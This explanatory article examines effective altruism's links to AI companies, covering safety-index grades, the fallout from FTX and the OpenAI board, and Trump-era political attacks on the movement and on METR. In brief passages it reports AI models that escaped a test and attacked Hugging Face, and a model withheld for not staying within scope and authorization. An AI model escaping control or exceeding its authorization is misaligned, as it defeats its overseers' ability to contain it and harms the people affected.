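Good signals are hard for unsafe companies to imitate. Suppose that 30 per cent of the promise-keepers in the earlier example have given up a valuable contract for the sake of safety, but only 5 per cent of the promise-breakers have. That makes 12 keepers and 3 breakers, so learning that a company has done this should raise the estimated probability that it keeps its promises from 40 to 80 per cent. A signal can be strong evidence even if most safe companies lack it, as long as it is very rare among unsafe ones.

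Published legal powers come closer to showing that a company is safe than a director's biography does. OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that its Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing that authority. The committee would keep these powers if Christiano left. But they are less useful against dangers that arise before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them.

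An outside audit is better still, if the auditor has full access and is free to publish bad news. Few companies allow this. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that almost no company had its safety evaluations reviewed by a genuinely independent party. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered outside testers money, which limits their independence, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Anthropic's safety framework commits to third-party audits, but one reviewer observed that the company still had no independent audit.

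The index itself is a convenient substitute for inspecting every company. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts examined nine companies on 37 indicators and graded them. These are the results for five of the companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
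| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

(One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, for the same score of 2.28.)

The ranking gives little support to treating an effective altruist on the board as a sign of safety, although the two companies best known for EA-linked oversight come first and second. Toner and McCauley had left OpenAI's board more than two years earlier and Christiano had not yet arrived, so OpenAI's grade is little evidence of what such directors achieve. DeepMind came close behind, although the reviewers couldn't identify anyone there who could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Three of the four indicators behind Anthropic's B for governance concern whistleblower protection, so that grade is mostly not about its trust.

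The grades have other limits. The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies claim. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July. The index also isn't independent of effective altruism. The institute endorsed the movement's definition of effective altruism, and two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have received research funding from EA-linked donors. However, the reviewers failed Elon Musk's company, xAI, even though Musk was an early donor to the institute.

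The most informative evidence is a promise that a company keeps when it would profit from breaking it. The index credits Anthropic with refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and losing the contract as a result. A company that cared only about money would have been unlikely to do that, although the refusal may also have pleased employees and other customers. The dispute concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would treat a model that might escape human control. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's other military work. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system.

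OpenAI also gave something up when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) traced the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so it would be a mistake to credit Christiano, who had joined less than three weeks earlier. The decision also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell anyway. The delay should raise an outsider's estimate of OpenAI, though by less than if the model had been dangerous but otherwise ready for customers.

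But companies have also changed promises before they had to keep them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warned that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it. A company that rewrites a promise before it comes due never technically breaks it, so anyone tracking these promises has to record the original wording and count revisions as well as breaches.

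The wording also has to be specific enough to check. After OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", NPR reported. That promise allows OpenAI to resume whenever it feels confident, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that confidence is justified.

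## Why do people with ties to effective altruism avoid the name?

People with ties to effective altruism avoid the name mainly because two scandals made it embarrassing, and because some never joined the movement or no longer agree with it. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies, because people give much the same answer in interviews either way.

### FTX and OpenAI

The name became damaging to use in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known example of "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. He had also signed the Giving What We Can pledge. FTX had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits, and FTX couldn't repay customers who wanted their money back. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Giving What We Can decided that he had broken the community's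 rules and removed him from its public list, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

Bankman-Fried hurt effective altruism's reputation more than a disgraced donor would usually hurt a cause's, because he said he was getting rich in order to do good, which some effective altruists had encouraged people to do. Anthropic had its own reason to avoid the subject, because FTX and Alameda had been early investors in the company, as Dagens PS reports.

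A year later, many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruists for nearly destroying OpenAI. The evidence favours the directors' own explanation, that they fired Sam Altman because they couldn't trust him. But in a 2025 discussion on the movement's forum, one participant said people in the AI industry still widely blamed effective altruists. The firing had put a sale of OpenAI employees' shares at risk, so the name "effective altruism" could now remind people in the industry of a threat to their own money.

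### What do people think of the name?

Most Americans have no opinion of effective altruism because they have never heard of it. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Only 1 or 2 per cent could explain effective altruism even loosely.

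The researchers asked those people what they thought of the movement, and gave people who hadn't heard of it a short description that mentioned charity evaluation, global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI.

| Respondents | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Could explain effective altruism | 65–70% | 20–28% |
| Had not heard of it and read the description | 57% | 7% |
| Democrats who read the description | 67% | 4% |
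| Republicans who read the description | 50% | 10% |

The figures in the top row are rough because they come from only about 50 to 110 people, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 5,600. Still, they suggest that most people who know the movement like it, but that dislike is more common among them than among people who have only just read about it.

FTX probably explains part of the hostility. Among people who could explain effective altruism clearly, those who had heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, while the others gave it 5.6. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much technology news they read. But 16 per cent of Americans had heard of FTX, many times more than could explain effective altruism, so most of them can't have connected the two. The share who had heard of FTX had also fallen three points from the previous year.

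The name matters more in the places where AI companies recruit. *Pulse 2024*, the report on an earlier round of the survey, suggests that awareness of the term could average over 10 per cent at elite American universities and is probably much higher than average among young people in Silicon Valley. At 10 per cent, if a recruiter for safety research spoke to 200 students at one of these universities, about 20 would know the term. If their views matched those in the national survey, 13 or 14 of them would like it and about five would dislike it.

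On those numbers, the name would help her more than it hurt her. But a senator, journalist or large investor who dislikes it can do far more damage than five students can, and leaders of AI companies have to deal with all three.

### "A bit of an outdated term"

In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" and didn't "identify with that terminology", and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who drafted the principles that guide the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

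Critics on the movement's forum replied with a long list of ties. Amodei's husband, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic that January, and one critic found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which described them as "both excited about effective altruism". Askell was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and had once been married to William MacAskill. Three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, had invested early in Anthropic, and several of the company's trustees had worked in or around the movement. Anthropic had also hired someone to lead work on the welfare of AI models, a subject few people outside the movement discuss.

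Some of these ties are poor evidence of what Amodei believes. She may not share her husband's philosophy, and investors choose companies for many reasons. The wedding website is better evidence, but only of what she thought eight years earlier. She is the best authority on whether she identifies with the term today. Her claim that she isn't an expert is harder to accept, unless she was comparing herself with her husband. The Centre for Effective Altruism and thousands of people still use the name she called "outdated". She may have meant that people around her used it less than they once did, which was probably true.

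Her defenders thought the critics were unfair. An Anthropic employee who calls himself an effective altruist wrote that many of his colleagues do too. He said Anthropic is much closer to the movement than almost any other large company, though much further from it than the movement's own organisations. He found the Wired quotations misleading in isolation and wouldn't have put it that way himself, but he thought it very hard to look good when a reporter is searching your past statements for hypocrisy.

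Others defended Amodei's right to keep her identity to herself. Some people avoid labels because they think it is harder to reason honestly about a group once you belong to it. Several participants also thought it was unfair to quote somebody's wedding website. One participant, who recruits for senior jobs in the movement, said a fair number of candidates had turned down such jobs because they didn't want strangers scrutinizing their personal lives on the forum. The critics answered that Amodei isn't an ordinary private person, because she helps run a company that says its technology could transform the world.

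Some people may also avoid the name because they disagree with other effective altruists. Much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists who think nobody should be building the kind of AI systems it builds. An Anthropic executive who called herself an effective altruist would be associating herself with people who want her company to stop.

Most seriously, critics asked why anyone should believe Anthropic's leaders about things outsiders can't check if they are evasive about something anyone can look up. A few sentences in a magazine may be too little evidence for that doubt. People are often guarded about their affiliations but careful about their work, and many more people are involved in a safety report than in an interview. Still, Amodei could have said candidly that the movement had influenced many people at Anthropic, that some still belonged to it, and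 that she didn't. This might have made an awkward headline, but it would have been hard to call dishonest.

Karnofsky has been more open. In 2026, after leading the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, he wrote on LessWrong that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community", Transformer reported. He acknowledged close ties to the community but named it after AI safety rather than effective altruism.

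### What the pledges reveal

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 brought these ties back into the news, because reporters wanted to know where the founders' money would go. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former employees on Giving What We Can's list, according to Infobae, while the Financial Times put the number at more than 60. The list includes three of the seven founders (Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark) and, according to madata.gr, Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) also names the safety researcher Evan Hubinger and the former employee Jacob Coxon.

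Fifty people is about 1 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The count includes people who have left, but it may also miss some current employees, and Transformer thinks that dozens or even hundreds have signed. Three of the seven founders, or 43 per cent, took the movement's pledge. The critics are right that people who took it are common at the top of the company, and Askell can fairly say that the movement isn't a theme of the whole organisation.

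Signing the pledge also doesn't make someone an effective altruist. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign, in 2010, the year before anyone voted on the movement's name. The pledge was then to fight poverty in developing countries, and Giving What We Can didn't broaden it to improving the lives of others until 2014. Amodei publicly explained a $10,000 gift to VillageReach, a charity that makes vaccines easier to get. His co-founder Jared Kaplan remembers that they spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charities do the most good, KSL reported. Amodei clearly shared the movement's ideas about giving from the start, but this doesn't show that he later agreed with it about AI or ever considered himself a member.

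The founders later promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which is far more money. If that 80 per cent was worth $112 billion at the listing price, all their shares were worth $140 billion, or $20 billion per founder if they held equal amounts. A tenth of three founders' shares would be $6 billion, which matches an estimate by The Economist that madata.gr cites. Eighty per cent of those shares would be $48 billion.

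But the founders haven't promised this money to the movement. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the amounts, timing and recipients are undecided. About half the staff take part in a separate programme for donating shares, in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for every one pledged. Far more people have joined that programme than have signed the 10 per cent pledge, perhaps because the match appeals to people regardless of their philosophy.

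Some of the giving doesn't resemble effective altruism. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a local charity called GLIDE and the San Francisco firefighters' toy programme. The US treasury secretary said at least one founder would also give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, KSL reported. Someone comparing causes by lives saved would struggle to justify spending on toys in one of the world's richest cities. But companies often give locally to be good neighbours, and $50 million is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic has put into its Public Benefit Fund.

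The fund may be a better guide to Anthropic's intentions once it starts giving. The company owns it outright and will decide how to spend the money, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Takvim reports that employees have meanwhile been inviting charities to the San Francisco offices to help them plan their own donations, and that animal welfare is among the favourite causes.

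Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, which is some evidence against the idea that the name is outdated. Three of them were recruiters, and companies usually send recruiters only where they expect to find people worth hiring.

### New names and narrower aims

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Transformer, the organisation said it changed its name because it had begun working with several donors at once and wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. Coefficient now runs separate funds for causes such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare, and invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years.

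The organisation's old name didn't mention effective altruism either, though people sometimes treat the name change as another case of someone avoiding the label. The explanation about donors also fits what the organisation has done. Separate funds make it easier for a donor who dislikes effective altruism to support a single cause, such as malaria treatment or AI research, and ignore the movement. That may have been a welcome side effect, but there is no good evidence that it was the purpose.

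Some local groups have gone further, replacing names that included "effective altruism" with neutral ones while working on much the same causes. Others, especially at universities, have become AI safety groups. 80,000 Hours, which once helped people compare causes before choosing a career, made AI its main focus in 2025.

An effective altruist who objected to these changes summed up the new message as "Thanks, we'll take it from here." On this view, cause prioritisation has already identified AI as the cause to work on, and people can now get on with that work. He accepted that 80,000 Hours had honest reasons for its change. AI was advancing quickly, and the movement's recruiters had long counted moves into AI careers as their main successes, so telling newcomers this was more candid. He also suspected a less admirable motive, the wish to cut ties with the past after FTX.

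Some researchers have long kept their distance from effective altruism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has written that he had found the Bay Area's effective altruists "intellectually dissatisfying" on AI risk since he began his doctorate at Berkeley. He thought they complained more than they contributed, deferred too much to one another, and had preferred armchair analysis to experiments. He also gives moral weight to special obligations and to what people deserve, which a strict longtermist calculation leaves out. He said the community had been "the only game in town on AI risk for a long time", and he hoped that AI safety would outgrow effective altruism.

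One reply to Hendrycks was that he was judging a worldwide movement by a single neighbourhood, and that many effective altruists share his complaints and reject strong longtermism. That describes the movement fairly, but nobody officially decides who belongs to it, and people often leave a group because of the part they know best.

### Is it better to drop the name?

The best argument for dropping the name is that AI safety work needs allies. Someone trying to pass a law on AI testing may need the votes of a trade unionist, a pastor and a retired general, who can support it without having a view on malaria nets or shrimp welfare. If she calls herself an effective altruist, she ties herself to those causes too, which gives each potential ally something to dislike. In AI policy the name has also become an insult, so using it invites a fight about the movement instead of the law.

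Dropping the name can also be more accurate. One commenter had met many scientists working on AI safety who had nothing to do with effective altruism, longtermism or fears of doom. He argued that because these scientists don't publish open letters or have billionaire donors, outsiders wrongly assume that effective altruists dominate the field. If he is right, calling the whole field effective altruist misrepresents most of the people in it.

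A neutral name can also mislead people. A student may join a group without learning that its organisers hope she will work on AI, or where its money comes from. Critics already accuse the movement of having used its work on poverty to recruit people for AI. A group that hides its ties to the movement in order to recruit people for AI could face much the same accusation, and omitting the name stops helping once someone searches for the organisers and finds those ties.

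Shared institutions such as conferences, student groups and career advisers helped train and recruit many of the people who now work at AI companies. If those people never acknowledge this help, donors will underestimate what the institutions achieve and give them too little, a common problem with anything that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. In Anthropic's case, some effective altruists replied that the founders may eventually give back far more than they took, and that hiring someone who wants to work on AI safety takes nothing from the movement.

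The effective altruist who complained about "we'll take it from here" fears that people who drop the name will come to treat AI safety as the goal and forget that the original goal was to do good. He described a partly fictionalised retreat held by a former effective altruism group with a new, neutral name. Only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected about 70 per cent. A few took offence at a talk on earning to give. He had also met people who had finished BlueDot Impact's AI safety course, apparently without learning that anyone worried about extinction.

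One reader of his essay described how this could happen to an organisation. It might hire experts from outside the movement for their connections. If they care a little less about preventing extinction than the founders do, the organisation's priorities shift slightly. Some of the staff who care most about extinction then leave because they dislike the shift, and the next round of hiring moves the organisation further. After a few rounds, the organisation has the influence it sought, but its staff no longer want to use it for the original purpose. Individuals can drift in a similar way, since someone who gained status among effective altruists by reducing the risk of extinction may gain it in Washington by meeting important officials.

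This story is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal, and keeping the name wouldn't necessarily prevent the drift. Another critic, who still uses the name for what they once loved, complained that the movement's AI safety work had become "a talent program for Anthropic". In this critic's account, the movement drifted while still calling itself effective altruism. Someone who had worked on both corporate and scrappier safety projects disagreed. He estimated that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the typical trust and safety team at a leading AI company, but more than 80 per cent of the people on the scrappiest AI safety projects he had worked on.

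The critic of the new names accepted that people who want broad alliances may reasonably keep quiet about their philosophy. He objected only when they disparage it. By that standard, a think tank does nothing wrong by leaving effective altruism off its website, though calling effective altruism outdated comes closer to disparaging it.

### Those who would keep it

Some effective altruists think that avoiding the name has made its reputation worse. If the public knows a hundred effective altruists, five of them notorious, and sixty of the respectable ones stop using the name, the notorious share rises from 5 per cent to 12.5 per cent, although nobody has behaved any worse. Each person who drops the name avoids some embarrassment but makes the name more embarrassing for those who keep it. Those who hold this view want people to say publicly that they belong, and the Centre for Effective Altruism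 has also said that it wants to build up the name.

In his interview with Mounk, MacAskill mainly defends the ideas behind effective altruism. He asks critics whether they disagree with the "effectiveness" part or the "altruism" part, and thinks people often confuse effective altruism with more controversial views such as utilitarianism. He once worked as a street fundraiser in Britain, where passers-by would agree to give ten pounds a month to a charity they had hardly thought about. If he had asked them to invest in his company, they would have refused or studied it carefully first. He wants people to take as much care over giving as they do over investing.

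Mounk objected that many donors aren't trying to do the most good, and may instead give because they love their home town or want to spread their faith. MacAskill agreed that not all giving has to be effective altruist, and that people may reasonably give out of gratitude or to show support for a cause. But he thought anyone with a middle-class income in a rich country should put some of it towards helping strangers as much as possible. He said that someone who saved a child from drowning one day and another from a fire the next would feel like a hero, and that people in rich countries can save a life every year.

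The survey partly supports MacAskill, since few people object to the ideas when they read a short description. But if most people like the ideas and the trouble comes from Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI board, a new name might serve the ideas better. The old name still helps people find the books, the arguments and others who take them seriously, and trace where an organisation's ideas came from.

One participant in the argument about Anthropic suggested that people who have really left the movement should admit they once belonged to it, and preferably explain what changed their minds.

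## How has the name been used in political fights over AI?

Opponents can still apply the name to people who have dropped it. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have called their critics effective altruists, often to suggest that hardly anyone would worry about AI without funding from a few rich donors. Some of the ties they point to are real and worth knowing about, but they have also used the name in a dispute unrelated to extinction, and instead of discussing whether AI is dangerous.

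### Accelerationists and a California bill

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a reaction against effective altruism and adapted its name partly to mock it, though Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) describes accelerationism as an offshoot. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023. Accelerationists argue that technology and competition have made people richer and healthier, that AI will do far more of this, and that delay therefore kills people. They call people who want to slow down "decels" or "doomers". After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, accelerationists could also argue that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a successful company.

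Competitors made a different charge. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Such rules would also have hurt Meta, because it gave its models away for anyone to download.

Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, made both charges. The bill would have required safety plans and outside audits from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Opponents presented it as an effective altruist project because one sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. They also pointed to a conflict of interest, since the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, owned part of Gray Swan AI, a security company that might have gained customers from the bill. Hendrycks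 gave up his stake and invited the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

Some supporters of the bill used the same tactic. After Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would harm universities and small developers, they pointed out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent, had backed her start-up. Neither shareholding showed whether the bill was good. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September because he thought a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security.

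### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Donald Trump's second administration opposed AI regulation from the start. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That July, Fortune (2025) called the launch of Trump's AI plan a victory lap for the accelerationists, whose leader in Washington was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief adviser on AI.

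In November Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, as Fortune (2025) reported. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups seeking strict rules or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

The sum roughly matches what Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given to AI safety by then. But that money funded a whole field, including technical research that most of the public has never heard of. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the supposed backers, had given far less before his fund collapsed. People also had their own reasons to distrust AI, such as fear for their jobs.

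In May 2026 the accusation reached some of Trump's own supporters. More than 60 people loyal to him, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First, which asked him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, and that some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign that looks grassroots but hides its rich donors. A conservative thinking of joining has reason to care who started the group. But Bannon is not an effective altruist, and critics still need to answer his reasons for signing, whoever drafted the letter.

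### A dispute about weapons

The administration's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was over the Pentagon's use of AI, not extinction. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", as quoted in MS NOW's *Hegseth shrugs at Grok scandals, partners with Musk’s generative AI model*. Anthropic then refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because it objected to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it lost its contract. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hegseth's complaint that "sanctimonious rhetoric" from effective altruism was being used to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

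The Pentagon had a serious argument that didn't depend on the effective altruism label. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither can easily control a software supplier. A military that needed each supplier's permission for each lawful mission would find it hard to plan a war. Anthropic could answer that a company may decline to sell something it thinks unsafe or wrong. A civil libertarian who had never heard of effective altruism might have refused the contract for the same reasons, and some effective altruists might have signed it. By calling the refusal effective altruism, Hegseth shifted the dispute from the state's powers to Anthropic's unusual associations.

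### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as The Standard reported, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The right-wing influencer DataRepublican says in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that the post received 170 million views. DataRepublican was one of several right-wing influencers who suspected a planned campaign and began tracing the money behind calls for a slowdown, and they kept coming across effective altruism.

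On 12 September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for slower AI development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it.

Trump responded in posts that Infostart's *Donald Trump szerint nem veszélyes a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) dates to Monday 14 September. He wrote that the people who said AI would destroy the world had recently said the same about climate change, and he called them revolutionaries for an evil cause. The same day, he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

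The Defense Department attacked the movement by name. An account belonging to its research office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, who runs the office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In another Fox appearance, he called the warnings a "coordinated campaign" to frighten people into decisions that would benefit established companies, according to Mother Jones. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

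The New York Post described effective altruists as "woke elitists" who wanted strict AI regulation. It also ran a story about Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, because his partner is a well-known sex writer, and barely discussed his work on AI. Some critics on the left used the name too, including Émile Torres, who called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026).

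The following week a memo circulated in the White House that called the movement catastrophist, "globalist" and cultish, according to an Axios report cited in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that a White House memo also accused effective altruists of choosing "shrimp over families". People farm and kill hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, and some effective altruists think the animals' suffering matters, but that question has no bearing on whether engineers can control an AI system.

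Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made a better argument by comparing AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In both, he said, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and restricts everyone else for their own good. This is a reasonable worry about experts who want power. But a few companies building superhuman AI are also deciding for everyone else, and in September's polls most Americans wanted development to slow down.

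### The argument about China

*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted by Hindustan Times, complains that critics of AI doomerism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", meaning to attack the people rather than their arguments. The Trump administration does also argue that slowing down would hand China the lead in AI. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, puts this fear at the centre of the administration's quarrel with the movement. Sacks made the argument in its simplest form when he compared stopping technology to ordering the tides to stop and concluded that America "might as well be the leader", as quoted by Smith (2026) in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*.

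AI already matters to weapons, intelligence and economic growth, so a country with far better AI might be able to dominate the others. American law can't slow Chinese laboratories. A treaty might, but software research is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a country gains most from cheating when its rival complies. If American companies were eight months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies worked at full speed, the Americans would make six months' progress and the Chinese twelve, cutting the lead to two months. After a second such year, China would be four months ahead.

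People who fear advanced AI have extra reasons to take this seriously. A country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time for testing. If China's government built the first extremely powerful system instead, it might take less care, or use the system to stay in power forever. Delay also has ordinary economic costs. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation argues that America grew rich by managing risks while it built, and that it should pursue safety without sacrificing growth.

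This is a strong argument against America slowing down alone, but a weaker one against Amodei's proposal, because he wanted companies and countries to coordinate. It also doesn't support the claim that the danger is a hoax, since a system nobody can control is no more useful to America than to China.

Officials deciding whether to slow AI development have to compare the risk of an AI catastrophe with the risk of Chinese dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent but raises the chance of Chinese dominance from 20 to 35 per cent. The slowdown is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as Chinese dominance. If it cuts the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point, and the chance of Chinese dominance rises by the same amount as before, a catastrophe would have to be more than thirty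 times as bad. Officials therefore need to know how large America's lead is, how much a slowdown would help, and whether inspectors could detect cheating. Knowing which advisers are effective altruists doesn't answer any of these questions.

### Replies and elections

Peter Singer first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that $2.6 billion in donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, at about $7,600 per life. That is a good reply to the charge that effective altruists care only about animal welfare and AI, but it doesn't address an official's worries about China.

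Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and is a former Anthropic trustee, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as a chance to explain them. He also said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health has received much more of its money for many years. That may change, because Coefficient's spending on AI safety is growing so fast. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes went untold.

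The administration meanwhile moved towards one of Amodei's requests at the end of September, when it persuaded Anthropic and other companies to sign an accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But by 9 October Trump was calling AI holdouts "THE ENEMY", according to *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026). The article, published in the far-right magazine The New American, defended constitutional rights against the administration's technological ambitions.

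November's midterm elections gave some evidence about whether donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Residents supported new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 direct votes on data centres with complete counts. The center said it couldn't tell how much AI had affected the races for Congress, and it doubted that restrictions on data centres would prevent a catastrophe. Still, residents can oppose data centres without a billionaire's influence, because the buildings are noisy and may raise their electricity bills.

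The attacks continued after the elections. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accused the Centre for Effective Altruism of paying recent graduates to pose as undergraduates and convert students. The job advertisement it quotes is for people who can build rapport with 18-year-olds, not for people who will lie about who they are. Students do have a real complaint if the organisers hide who pays them.

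### Can METR judge Anthropic?

In his essay, Amodei suggested METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of the evaluators that companies should let in. The New York Post objected that METR was too close to effective altruism and to Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) lists the Post's main claims and adds the Amodei family's tie to Holden Karnofsky. Others soon added claims about money and friendships.

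| Tie | Does it matter to METR's judgement of Anthropic? |
|---|---|
| METR began inside an organisation led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague | Somewhat, though METR separated from it in 2023 |
| METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was active in effective altruism at university | Little by itself |
| METR's chief scientist and several staff came from Oxford | No |
| Amodei's sister married Karnofsky | Little, since neither of them works at METR |
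| A foundation that holds Anthropic shares helps to fund METR | A lot, if true |
| Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies | A lot |

The claim about shares comes from the Substack writer Kevin Bass, and Protos reported it without checking. Forbes had estimated that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna donated at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would have been worth over $7 billion at the company's valuation in May 2026. Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in his foundation, and Alexander Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient. Neither reply shows whether a donor to METR would lose money if METR wrote a damaging report. If the 0.8 per cent figure is right, a 5 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would have cost the foundation nearly $400 million, over five times what METR raised in six months.

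METR defends itself by pointing to its funding rules. It says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its donors include the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as organisations with ties to effective altruism. These rules stop Anthropic from paying for a good report, but they don't cover friendships or donors who own shares. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff.

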